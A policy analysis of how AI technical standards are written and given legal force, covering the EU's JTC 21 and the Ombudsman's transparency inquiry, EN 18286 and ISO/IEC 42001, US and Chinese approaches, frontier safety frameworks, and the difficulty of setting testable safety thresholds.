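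Even an accurate headcount wouldn't show who has influence, because a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national committees, while a small company or charity usually joins one. An anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. If that is typical, a committee could appear to have broad agreement when only a few companies agree.

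The national committees decide how countries vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed on rather than their employer's. But they could influence how the committee reached that position, and one expert said it was possible to abstain in a way that made everyone else object.

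### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. The complaint was against the Commission because the Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards and how, because the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law.

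Many standards affect the public without anyone asking how they were written. But the AI Act is the first law under which companies can use harmonised standards to show that they respect fundamental rights, as the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell have observed. An expert in toy safety can test whether a toy catches fire, whereas it is much less obvious that a committee of engineers should decide how much bias is acceptable in software that screens job applicants. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) had already questioned whether standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy for such decisions.

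European Ombudsman Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission thirteen questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Commission had previously said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She found this hard to reconcile with a 2016 ruling that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

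The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the final standards, but said CEN and CENELEC were responsible for the technical content. It said it couldn't provide the experts' affiliations because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also argued that a draft becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites the finished standard. It said that until then, the public has no overriding interest in seeing drafts or minutes, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

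CEN and CENELEC sent a shorter reply, which the Commission attached to its own. Their rules restrict working documents to the organisations that cooperate in the work, but anybody can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. These efforts help people follow the general progress of the work, but they don't show outsiders whom a particular expert works for.

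The confidentiality rule for experts is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The fuller wording in the Commission's reply applies this ban to people who use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes, and allows disclosure with consent. Still, at least one participant from a non-profit understood the rules as forbidding any discussion of who was on the committee.

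The Commission also defended industry's large role. It argued that turning a law into technical requirements takes specialised knowledge, much of which is inside companies, and that companies know whether a requirement is workable because they are the main users of the standards. The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it badly needs.

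This is a good argument for letting companies take part, but a much weaker one for keeping their participation confidential. An engineer from Microsoft would know just as much if JTC 21 published her name and employer. Whether to publish the minutes is harder to judge, because people might be less willing to admit problems or compromise if their competitors and customers could read about it.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work and tries to include different groups, but said that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The Court had ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing approved harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and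 lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more transparency from the standards bodies.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's proposed reform of European standardisation includes new transparency requirements, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

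## How does a voluntary standard come to bind companies?

Companies are formally free to ignore a technical standard, because standards bodies can't fine anybody. A standard becomes hard to ignore when somebody with power over the company, such as a legislator, customer, insurer or judge, starts to use it. This is much of the reason it matters who sits in JTC 21. For AI, the best-documented case is European law. Some customers already ask for certificates, but claims about what insurers and judges will do are still mostly forecasts.

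### Customers, insurers and courts

A large company can't inspect how every supplier works, so it may ask for certification, a third party's written statement that the supplier meets a standard. The supplier can refuse, but it would lose the contract. Under its supplier-vetting programme, Microsoft already asks some suppliers of AI systems for sensitive uses to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Mostly, though, big buyers put this pressure on smaller suppliers. Few customers can dictate terms to a leading AI developer, and, as Cihon pointed out, nobody buys its basic research.

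Governments are bigger customers. Countries that have joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement are supposed to base their technical specifications on international standards where these exist, which favors ISO standards. For AI, the evidence so far is that governments encourage the use of standards more than they require it. In 2024 the White House budget office encouraged federal agencies to draw on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework when they used AI in ways that could affect people's rights or safety. A new administration replaced those instructions about a year later. A government can adopt or drop purchasing rules quickly because neither requires a new law.

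Insurers can charge more, or refuse cover, if a client doesn't follow a standard. An early precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s with the support of American fire insurers, who were paying for buildings burned down by faulty wiring. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, is trying something similar. In 2025 it launched a standard for AI agents, along with audits and insurance based on it. This may work for common and fairly inexpensive failures, such as a customer-service agent promising refunds that it shouldn't. It is less promising for catastrophes, because insurers set prices from past claims and there are none. The losses could also be larger than any insurer could pay.

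Courts could use standards when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. If an AI system injures someone, the victim can cite a published standard as evidence of what careful developers do, and the company can cite its compliance. Neither is conclusive in American law. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have picked up. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A frontier AI developer that met a weak standard while knowing about a worse danger might lose for the same reason.

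For AI standards, this remains a prediction. In *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), BSI, which sells the British edition of the new European standard on quality management, advertises lower liability exposure and greater confidence among customers and investors as benefits of the standard. The standard is too new to show whether courts or investors care about it.

### What citation in EU law gives a company

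Since the 1980s, the EU has left the technical detail of many product laws, such as those on toys and lifts, to standards bodies. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the AI Act borrows this method from product safety, unlike the EU's earlier laws on data protection and online platforms.

Most of the standards the Commission requested are for what the Act calls high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market.

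Article 17 of the Act requires a provider of CV-sorting software, for example, to have a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing and testing the software, handling data, monitoring the software after sale, reporting serious incidents and dealing with the authorities. Without a harmonised standard, the provider has to work out for itself how thorough these procedures should be, and then persuade the authorities that it is right. A standard has no special legal effect until it is cited, but a provider that follows a cited standard gains the presumption of conformity. The law firm CMS stresses that this is not automatic approval. Officials can still ask questions, but the burden of proof has shifted in the provider's favour.

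The provider can still ignore the standard and prove its compliance another way, but it would then pay for its own legal and technical analysis and risk an authority disagreeing. Most companies will probably find it cheaper to follow the standard, which is how a voluntary standard can become the usual way to comply with the law.

So far the Commission has cited one such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026. Arthur Cox describes the benefit as a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, gives a slightly wider scope based on an annex to the standard: the first paragraph of Article 17 and one sentence of Article 11, on technical documentation. On either reading, the presumption doesn't cover the Act's requirements for the system itself. The CV-sorting company could follow EN 18286 fully and still have to show separately that its data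 are good enough, the software is accurate, and a human can oversee it.

Even for quality management, the standard is more useful to some companies than to others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option previously open only to the very smallest. Small and medium-sized companies may therefore have less reason to follow the full standard. Larger companies can't rely only on certificates they already hold. In a webinar for prospective users, BSI (2026) compared Article 17, which sets out the duty, with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. It found that neither standard covers reporting serious incidents or communicating with the authorities.

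### The standards that are still missing

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Apart from quality management, these are:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- record-keeping, meaning automatic logs of what a system does
- transparency towards the people who use the system
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness, meaning how well a system copes with errors and unusual conditions
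- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment, meaning how to check that a system meets the requirements

None of these nine had a cited standard in October 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month, lists every standard except the one on quality management as still under development. The missing standards include most of what a safety researcher would want to influence. A quality management standard can require a company to have a testing procedure, but the standards on accuracy and robustness would have to specify what the tests should measure.

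There is a larger gap for frontier AI. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and a harmonised standard could give their providers a presumption of conformity too. But according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not asked anyone to write one by October 2026. It instead points developers to a code of practice that gives no such presumption, so the strongest legal advantage a voluntary standard can offer is not yet available for the models that worry AI safety researchers most.

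### From request to citation

The whole process took about 41 months for EN 18286:

- **22 May 2023.** The European Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC while the AI Act was still a proposal. The first deadline was April 2025.
- **June 2025.** CEN and CENELEC had missed the deadline, so the Commission updated the request and gave them until August. They missed that too.
- **30 October 2025.** The draft of EN 18286 went out for public enquiry, which lasted until 22 January 2026.
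- **11 June 2026.** The formal vote closed, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard.
- **12 July 2026.** CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.
- **14 October 2026.** The Commission's decision to cite the standard took effect. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports.

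About 29 of these months passed before the public saw a draft, and the rest took less than a year. Most of the time went into writing the text and getting experts to agree on it, while legislators were still changing the law it was meant to support. Faster voting would therefore have saved little. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed the AI standards to skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry, according to Longterm Wiki, but EN 18286 went through one anyway.

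### How late standards helped to delay the law

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. By late 2025 it was clear that most of the standards wouldn't be ready.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules start to apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

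The European Parliament and the member states dropped this link. The final regulation, which they signed on 8 July 2026, sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed these dates as the latest limits. The duties therefore apply on those dates whether or not JTC 21 has finished. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension.

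In the regulation's preamble, the European Union gives late standards as one reason for the delay, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national enforcement authorities. The standards therefore probably don't explain the delay by themselves. Companies had also lobbied for more time, and late standards gave them a respectable argument.

Fixed dates give companies less reason to delay the standards. Under the Commission's version, a company that wanted to put off the high-risk rules would have had a reason to slow down the committee writing the standards, and Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees already suspected some companies of causing delays. Under the final version, delaying the standards no longer moves the date, and it leaves companies without a presumption of conformity when the duties begin. However, legislators have already postponed the rules once, partly because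 standards were late, so companies may expect another postponement despite the fixed dates.

The delay also lets some systems escape the rules permanently. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The extra sixteen months could permanently exempt a private employer's CV-sorting software, although most AI companies change their products too often to benefit for long.

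### Who may read a harmonised standard

Standards bodies usually hold copyright in their standards and sell them to pay for the work. This is ordinary for a standard about screw threads, but more troubling when meeting the standard helps determine whether a company has obeyed the law.

The EU's Court of Justice considered the problem in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, decided on 5 March 2024. Two non-profits, one American and one Irish, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing how much nickel is released by products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

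The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It had already held in 2016, in a dispute about crushed rock under a Dublin building, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because of its legal effects. In the 2024 case it reasoned that people need to find out what the law requires, including whether a product they have bought meets it, so the public had an overriding interest in seeing the four standards.

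The judgment covered only the Commission's duty to release documents it holds when somebody asks for them. It didn't order CEN to put its catalogue online for free, and the Court didn't decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. More than two years later, iTeh Standards was still selling EN 18286 as a PDF download.

Access matters for AI safety because outsiders learn little from a company's claim to follow a standard if they can't read the standard. A researcher who suspects that a testing requirement is too weak needs to see its exact wording. But national standards bodies depend partly on selling standards. If they raised membership fees to replace that income, free access could make standards easier to read but make it harder for a small non-profit to help write them.

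### The Commission's reform proposal

In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting the average development time for all European standards, not just those on AI, from six years to four. The Brussels Times reports that under the plan, the Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and companies could use interim results to help show that they comply.

An average development time of four years would still have been too long for the AI Act's timetable. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the Commission's request to citation and still arrived after the original deadline for the high-risk rules. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since an average development time needn't start with the request or end with the citation. Even so, a law on a fast-moving technology needs either much faster standards or work on them that starts well before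 the law passes.

The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", which are technical rules that it adopts itself when a standard isn't ready. The AI Act already provides for these, and following them gives a presumption of conformity just as a harmonised standard does. But legislators cited late common specifications as well as late standards when they explained the delay to the high-risk rules. Writing good requirements for an AI system takes expertise and agreement, whether the Commission or a standards body does it.

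Common specifications would still move decisions from standards committees to officials. A company with many employees on national committees would have less control over the text, and safety organisations could make their case to officials instead of joining several committees. Those organisations might also lose the argument, since companies can lobby officials too.

Other parts of the proposal would let organisations outside the official European bodies contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, and would allow wider use of specifications they have already written. This could suit AI safety, where much of the relevant knowledge is in research groups that have never dealt with CEN, but it could equally suit a group of large companies with a specification ready to submit.

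The Commission also wants to strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. A duty to include non-profits may not achieve much unless someone pays for their time. Dedicated repositories would give free access to standards that support EU law, which would turn the Court's ruling into a general rule.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

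NIST can't require anybody to follow its AI Risk Management Framework. A 1995 statute directs federal agencies to use private standards where practical instead of writing their own. But an agency first needs a law to enforce, and the United States has no federal law like the AI Act that a standard could be attached to.

Some states have given the framework limited legal weight. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the state postponed the law before anyone could use the defence. Like the EU's presumption of conformity, these provisions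 reward companies for following an outside text, but they offer a defence after a violation instead of helping a company show that it complied.

California took another approach in its 2025 law on frontier AI (SB 53). The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. It doesn't name a standard or require developers to adopt one, but they have to follow their published frameworks, and the state can fine them if they don't. A developer that writes a voluntary standard into its framework is therefore bound by it. This may discourage the more cautious companies from promising anything precise.

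Audit laws, which Illinois and California adopted in 2026, can also give a standard force, because auditors need criteria to audit against. If a statute names a standard, companies have to meet it to pass. If it names none, an auditor can still check whether a developer has kept its own promises, but a developer that promised little will pass easily. Auditors may then use a published standard because they need common criteria, and the standard would gain influence even though no legislator chose it.

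### Mandatory standards in China

China's standardisation law divides national standards into recommended ones, which companies may usually ignore, and mandatory ones. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard. The state must also publish the text of mandatory standards for free, so on this point a Chinese company has had easier access to its legal obligations than a European one.

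The clearest example for AI is GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content. It took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies. The rules establish who has to label what, and the standard specifies how to do it. A provider has to add one label that people can notice and another in the file's metadata, where software can find it. On an image, the height of the label's text must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shorter side. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or tones that spell "AI" in Morse code.

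Unlike a European provider, a Chinese company doesn't have to weigh the cost of following this standard against the cost of proving compliance some other way. The state can also act quickly because it doesn't need to wait for a private body to finish its work. However, the authorities chose a subject where the requirement is easy to state and check. An inspector can measure a label's height with a ruler, but has no comparable way to measure whether a model would deceive the people testing it.

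## What can a standard require while the science of AI safety is unsettled?

China's rule on the height of an AI label is a simple performance standard, which sets a measurable result that a product must reach and a way to test it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard and doesn't specify a result. Many AI safety researchers would like standards to set measurable results, such as a limit on how much help a model can give someone building a weapon. But they don't agree on how to measure these results, and a committee can write rules about a company's procedures before they do.

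### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), to give the standard its formal title, take up about a dozen pages. A company has to:

- decide which of its activities the management system covers, and write this down
- adopt an AI policy that commits it to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement
- set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones
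- assess risks by a method that gives consistent results when repeated, and consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself
- choose safeguards, compare them with a list in an annex, and justify in writing whatever it includes or leaves out
- have the responsible managers approve the plan and accept the risk that remains
- assess how its AI systems could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse
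- keep records, audit itself, and correct what it finds wrong

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 safeguards under nine objectives in the annex. Much of the standard's other wording comes from a template that ISO's management system standards share. This is probably why a company that wants an AI certificate also has to determine whether climate change is relevant to it.

These duties have some value because they require a company to consider how people might misuse its product, which it may never have done, and require a named manager to accept the remaining risk. The text also partly addresses the objection that experts in JTC 21 raised to ISO's idea of risk. It defines risk very broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", but a note allows a company to use the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51 instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes that definition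 as the probability and severity of harm to people, which is much closer to what safety researchers mean. But the company chooses which definition to use and decides how much harm is acceptable.

### Two companies with the same certificate

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, sell chatbots that answer patients' questions about medicines. Each tests its chatbot and estimates how often it gives an answer that could seriously hurt somebody. Alder's managers will accept one such answer in a million, and they delay the launch for a year to reach that rate. Birch's managers will accept one in a thousand. They add a notice telling patients to consult a doctor, record their reasons, and launch. At a million questions a day each, Alder's chatbot gives about one dangerous answer a day and Birch's gives about a thousand.

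Both companies could comply with ISO/IEC 42001. Each has risk criteria, a repeatable assessment, written reasons for its safeguards and a manager's approval. Birch would still have to comply with any law on medical software, and an auditor could object if its estimates were careless. But the auditor couldn't fail Birch solely on the grounds that one in a thousand is too many, because the standard sets no limit.

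A certificate shows that a company has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks, but it doesn't show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). It may not cover the whole company, because the company sets the scope of the management system. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI that controls physical machines, therefore keeps the auditor's verdict and adds a separate diagnosis of the AI system's security.

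### What a performance standard would need

To write a performance standard, a committee needs an agreed hazard, a valid test and a threshold it can justify. Toy flammability standards can meet all three conditions. People agree that a burning toy can injure a child. A laboratory can hold a flame to the toy and time how fast the fire spreads, and the committee can set a maximum speed that gives a child time to get away.

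One danger is that an AI model helps someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. There is fairly broad agreement that this is a hazard. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, show that the EU's code of practice, California's law and a Chinese government-backed framework all cover biological weapons. People agree less about how bad an event has to be to count, though a committee could probably settle on a figure. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite a definition of catastrophic harm that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while Zhang and colleagues count dozens of casualties as enough.

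Finding a valid test is much harder. One Chinese framework uses sets of biology questions, but a model that answers questions about viruses well won't necessarily help a beginner much in a laboratory. A more direct test would give beginners a harmless laboratory task, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. That could take months, and the result would depend on what the other half were allowed to use. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, treats the choice of this baseline as an open question. If the comparison group can use last year's model, each new model may appear to add little danger, even if several years of small additions have made the task far easier.

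Even with a good test, the committee wouldn't know where to put the threshold. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. If 100 people a year made the attempt, the model would add about 900 expected deaths a year. If only one person tried, it would add nine. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, so the committee couldn't say whether the model was safe enough. The Frontier Model Forum also says that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires public discussion. Its members have an interest in the answer, so they shouldn't settle it among themselves.

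In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell consider performance thresholds for AI "nearly impossible" to set at present, because test results depend so much on the situation and the training data. This is too strong as a general claim. China's GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard for generative AI services, covers 31 categories of risk and includes numerical thresholds, according to Zhang and colleagues. The authorities there were willing to decide what was acceptable. However, Chinese rules of this kind deal mainly with content and security rather than catastrophes, and an official threshold doesn't make the test behind it valid.

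### The rules companies write for themselves

The leading developers have written their own rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum dates the first ones to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an introduction to the idea around the same time. More than a dozen companies have since published their own. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, explains how the company will test for it, and lists the safeguards the company will add if a model has that ability. For example, a company might promise to protect a model against theft much more carefully once the model can help people make weapons.

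The frameworks look like performance standards, except that the company chooses the hazard, the test and the threshold. Feakins and colleagues compare them with the safety integrity levels that engineers use in other fields. Engineers assess a hazard to determine how much the safeguards must reduce the risk. Carmakers can take their levels from an international standard, ISO 26262, while AI developers set their own.

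Feakins and colleagues find the same gap when they examine safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. In established industries, developers can derive detailed safety requirements from regulations and standards. Frontier AI has no comparable set of requirements, so a developer writing a safety case must also decide what the case should prove. Feakins and colleagues reviewed the literature and did not fully survey standards, but their finding is consistent with the difficulty of finding a test and threshold for biological weapons.

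A company can also withdraw a rule it wrote. Anthropic's policy used to include a pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy commits the company to less, but it relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports that may help outsiders learn more about the risks.

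Anthropic's change is understandable if a pause would only have let a less careful company get ahead. Cihon wanted shared standards because of this Prisoner's Dilemma. But Anthropic didn't need any other company or committee to agree to the change. It could also have stopped following a voluntary ISO standard, but it couldn't have rewritten the standard, and outsiders could still have used the original text to judge the company. California's law requires a large developer to publish its reasons when it makes an important change to its framework. This makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, but doesn't prevent it.

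### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a shared standard. Its safety and security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

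Zhang and colleagues write that the chapter has a developer divide risks into tiers based on what its models can measurably do. At least one tier has to be beyond any current model, and the developer estimates when its models will reach it. The developer also chooses when during development it will test again. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

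A regulator can easily check whether a report arrived within two days, but the tiers are harder to check because each developer defines its own. Other parts of the code resemble a management system standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment that requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. Companies as different as Alder and Birch could do all of this. But under the AI Act, a regulator can challenge their choices, whereas an ISO auditor mainly checks that they followed their own process.

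Other documents have already built on the code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the safety and security chapter and leaves blanks for a company to fill in. Anyone can copy it for free, which helps a small developer with no experience of such documents but would also help a company that only wanted to look responsible.

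### Standards bodies begin work on frontier AI

Standards bodies have started to work on some of the same problems. Singapore has proposed an SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 250 experts attended the April 2026 meeting that considered the proposal.

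James Gealy of SaferAI edits that standard, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. He also co-edits the European standard on AI risk management and leads a preliminary project on the safety of AI models. His position gives SaferAI a much larger part in the drafting than its attendance in Copenhagen would suggest, though an editor can't impose a text on a committee.

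American companies have their own project, a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI, such as biological threats and advanced cyberattacks. INCITS, whose AI committee feeds into SC 42, is developing it, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites people to help write it. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading laboratories' association, has publicly supported the project. These laboratories, whose absence Cihon complained of in 2019, now have a chance to influence a standard early through the Forum, but this also brings a risk of capture.

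The Frontier Model Forum has already tried to influence a more general standard on testing. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it argued that testing frontier AI differs significantly from testing other AI, partly because developers first have to work out in detail how somebody might cause harm. It wanted the draft to be clearer about how hard it is to specify the abilities and risks of general-purpose models. This is a fair point, as the example of biological weapons shows, but it is also convenient for companies that would prefer no fixed limit.

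The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. The standards are more systematic, but the paper finds that they are often abstract, weren't designed for frontier AI and don't keep up with it. It recommends combining the frameworks and standards. So far, judging by their stated aims, the new projects seem likely to standardise tests and procedures, not set a maximum level of danger.

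### Can a standard certify respect for rights?

Gornet and Maxwell would object to some thresholds even if the tests were perfect. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that nobody can use a technical standard to certify respect for fundamental rights, because a judge has to decide from the circumstances whether a company has violated somebody's rights.

The main example is fairness, which has several mathematical definitions that can conflict. Suppose a court uses software to predict who will commit another crime. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and the software labels 50 people as dangerous, 40 of them correctly. In another group of 100, 20 will reoffend, and it labels 20 people as dangerous, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the people labeled dangerous will reoffend, which sounds fair. But the software wrongly labels 10 of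 the 50 people who won't reoffend in the first group (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%), so someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled dangerous in the first group.

A committee that put either definition of fairness into a standard would be deciding who is harmed by a system's mistakes. Gornet and Maxwell think legislators and judges should make that decision. They also object that a threshold for unfairness is in effect a permitted level of discrimination, and that a company that met it might stop trying to improve. The CE mark, which high-risk systems carry under the AI Act, could also mislead the public. Many consumers mistake it for a guarantee of quality, although breast implants with the mark have turned out to be seriously defective.

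Gornet and Maxwell still think a standard can usefully list the ways of measuring fairness, describe how to carry out an impact assessment, and require companies to report results in the same form, so that regulators and judges can compare them. They think it shouldn't specify which measure matters most or how much unfairness is acceptable.

The best reply is that somebody has to choose a threshold anyway. If the standard doesn't contain one, the company selling the software chooses its own, probably in private, as Birch did. A published minimum at least lets other people argue about the number. Meeting that minimum needn't prevent a court from finding discrimination, just as a driver can be careless while keeping to the speed limit.

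The European Commission's involvement in standards work also partly answers the complaint that private committees have no democratic authority. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission had taken an unusually active part in working group discussions about fundamental rights. They relied partly on off-the-record conversations, so outsiders can't check all of their evidence. They also warn that this kind of political intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

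These replies justify publishing measurements and perhaps minimum thresholds, but they don't justify treating a company that meets those thresholds as having respected people's rights. Gornet and Maxwell are therefore right about certification. Their argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because societies already decide how much risk of death to accept from nuclear power, and a limit on how much an AI system can help with biological weapons would be a similar decision. The main obstacle to such a limit is still the lack of a good test.

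### Tests that wear out before the standard is ready

A test can also become useless while a committee is still discussing it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the test exhausted, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). An SC 42 standard usually takes three years, and EN 18286 took 41 months. Even at twice its usual speed, SC 42 would need 18 months.

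Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. A draft standard that included the original problems would have included their errors too.

Tests for dangerous abilities can become too easy to be informative, as mathematics tests can, though skill at mathematics isn't a hazard in itself. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy test of whether it can help make a weapon. Once every new model passes, the results are no longer reassuring, but they don't prove that the models are dangerous either, so researchers need a harder test.

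A standard can specify the method of testing and leave the questions to a separate document. Under existing rules for standards, a citation with a date refers only to that edition, while a citation without one refers to the latest edition. A committee could therefore cite a benchmark without a date and let its maintainers replace questions that are no longer useful. MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks and takes part in ISO's work, wants standards to refer to open benchmarks, so that a start-up can use the same tests as a large company without paying for a licence. However, if the citation has no date, the benchmark's maintainers could make the requirement stricter or weaker without a vote by any country. Developers might also train their models on the published questions, deliberately or not.

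### Should standards bodies wait?

People who want to wait fear that an early standard will lock in weak practices. Once companies have paid for certificates and auditors have learned the rules, both have a reason to resist change. The danger is greater for a harmonised standard, because a company that already has the presumption of conformity gains little legally by doing more. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety cases into "hard standards" for a related reason. A safety case is supposed to change as the developer learns more about the system, and a rigid version could become what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise in approving documents.

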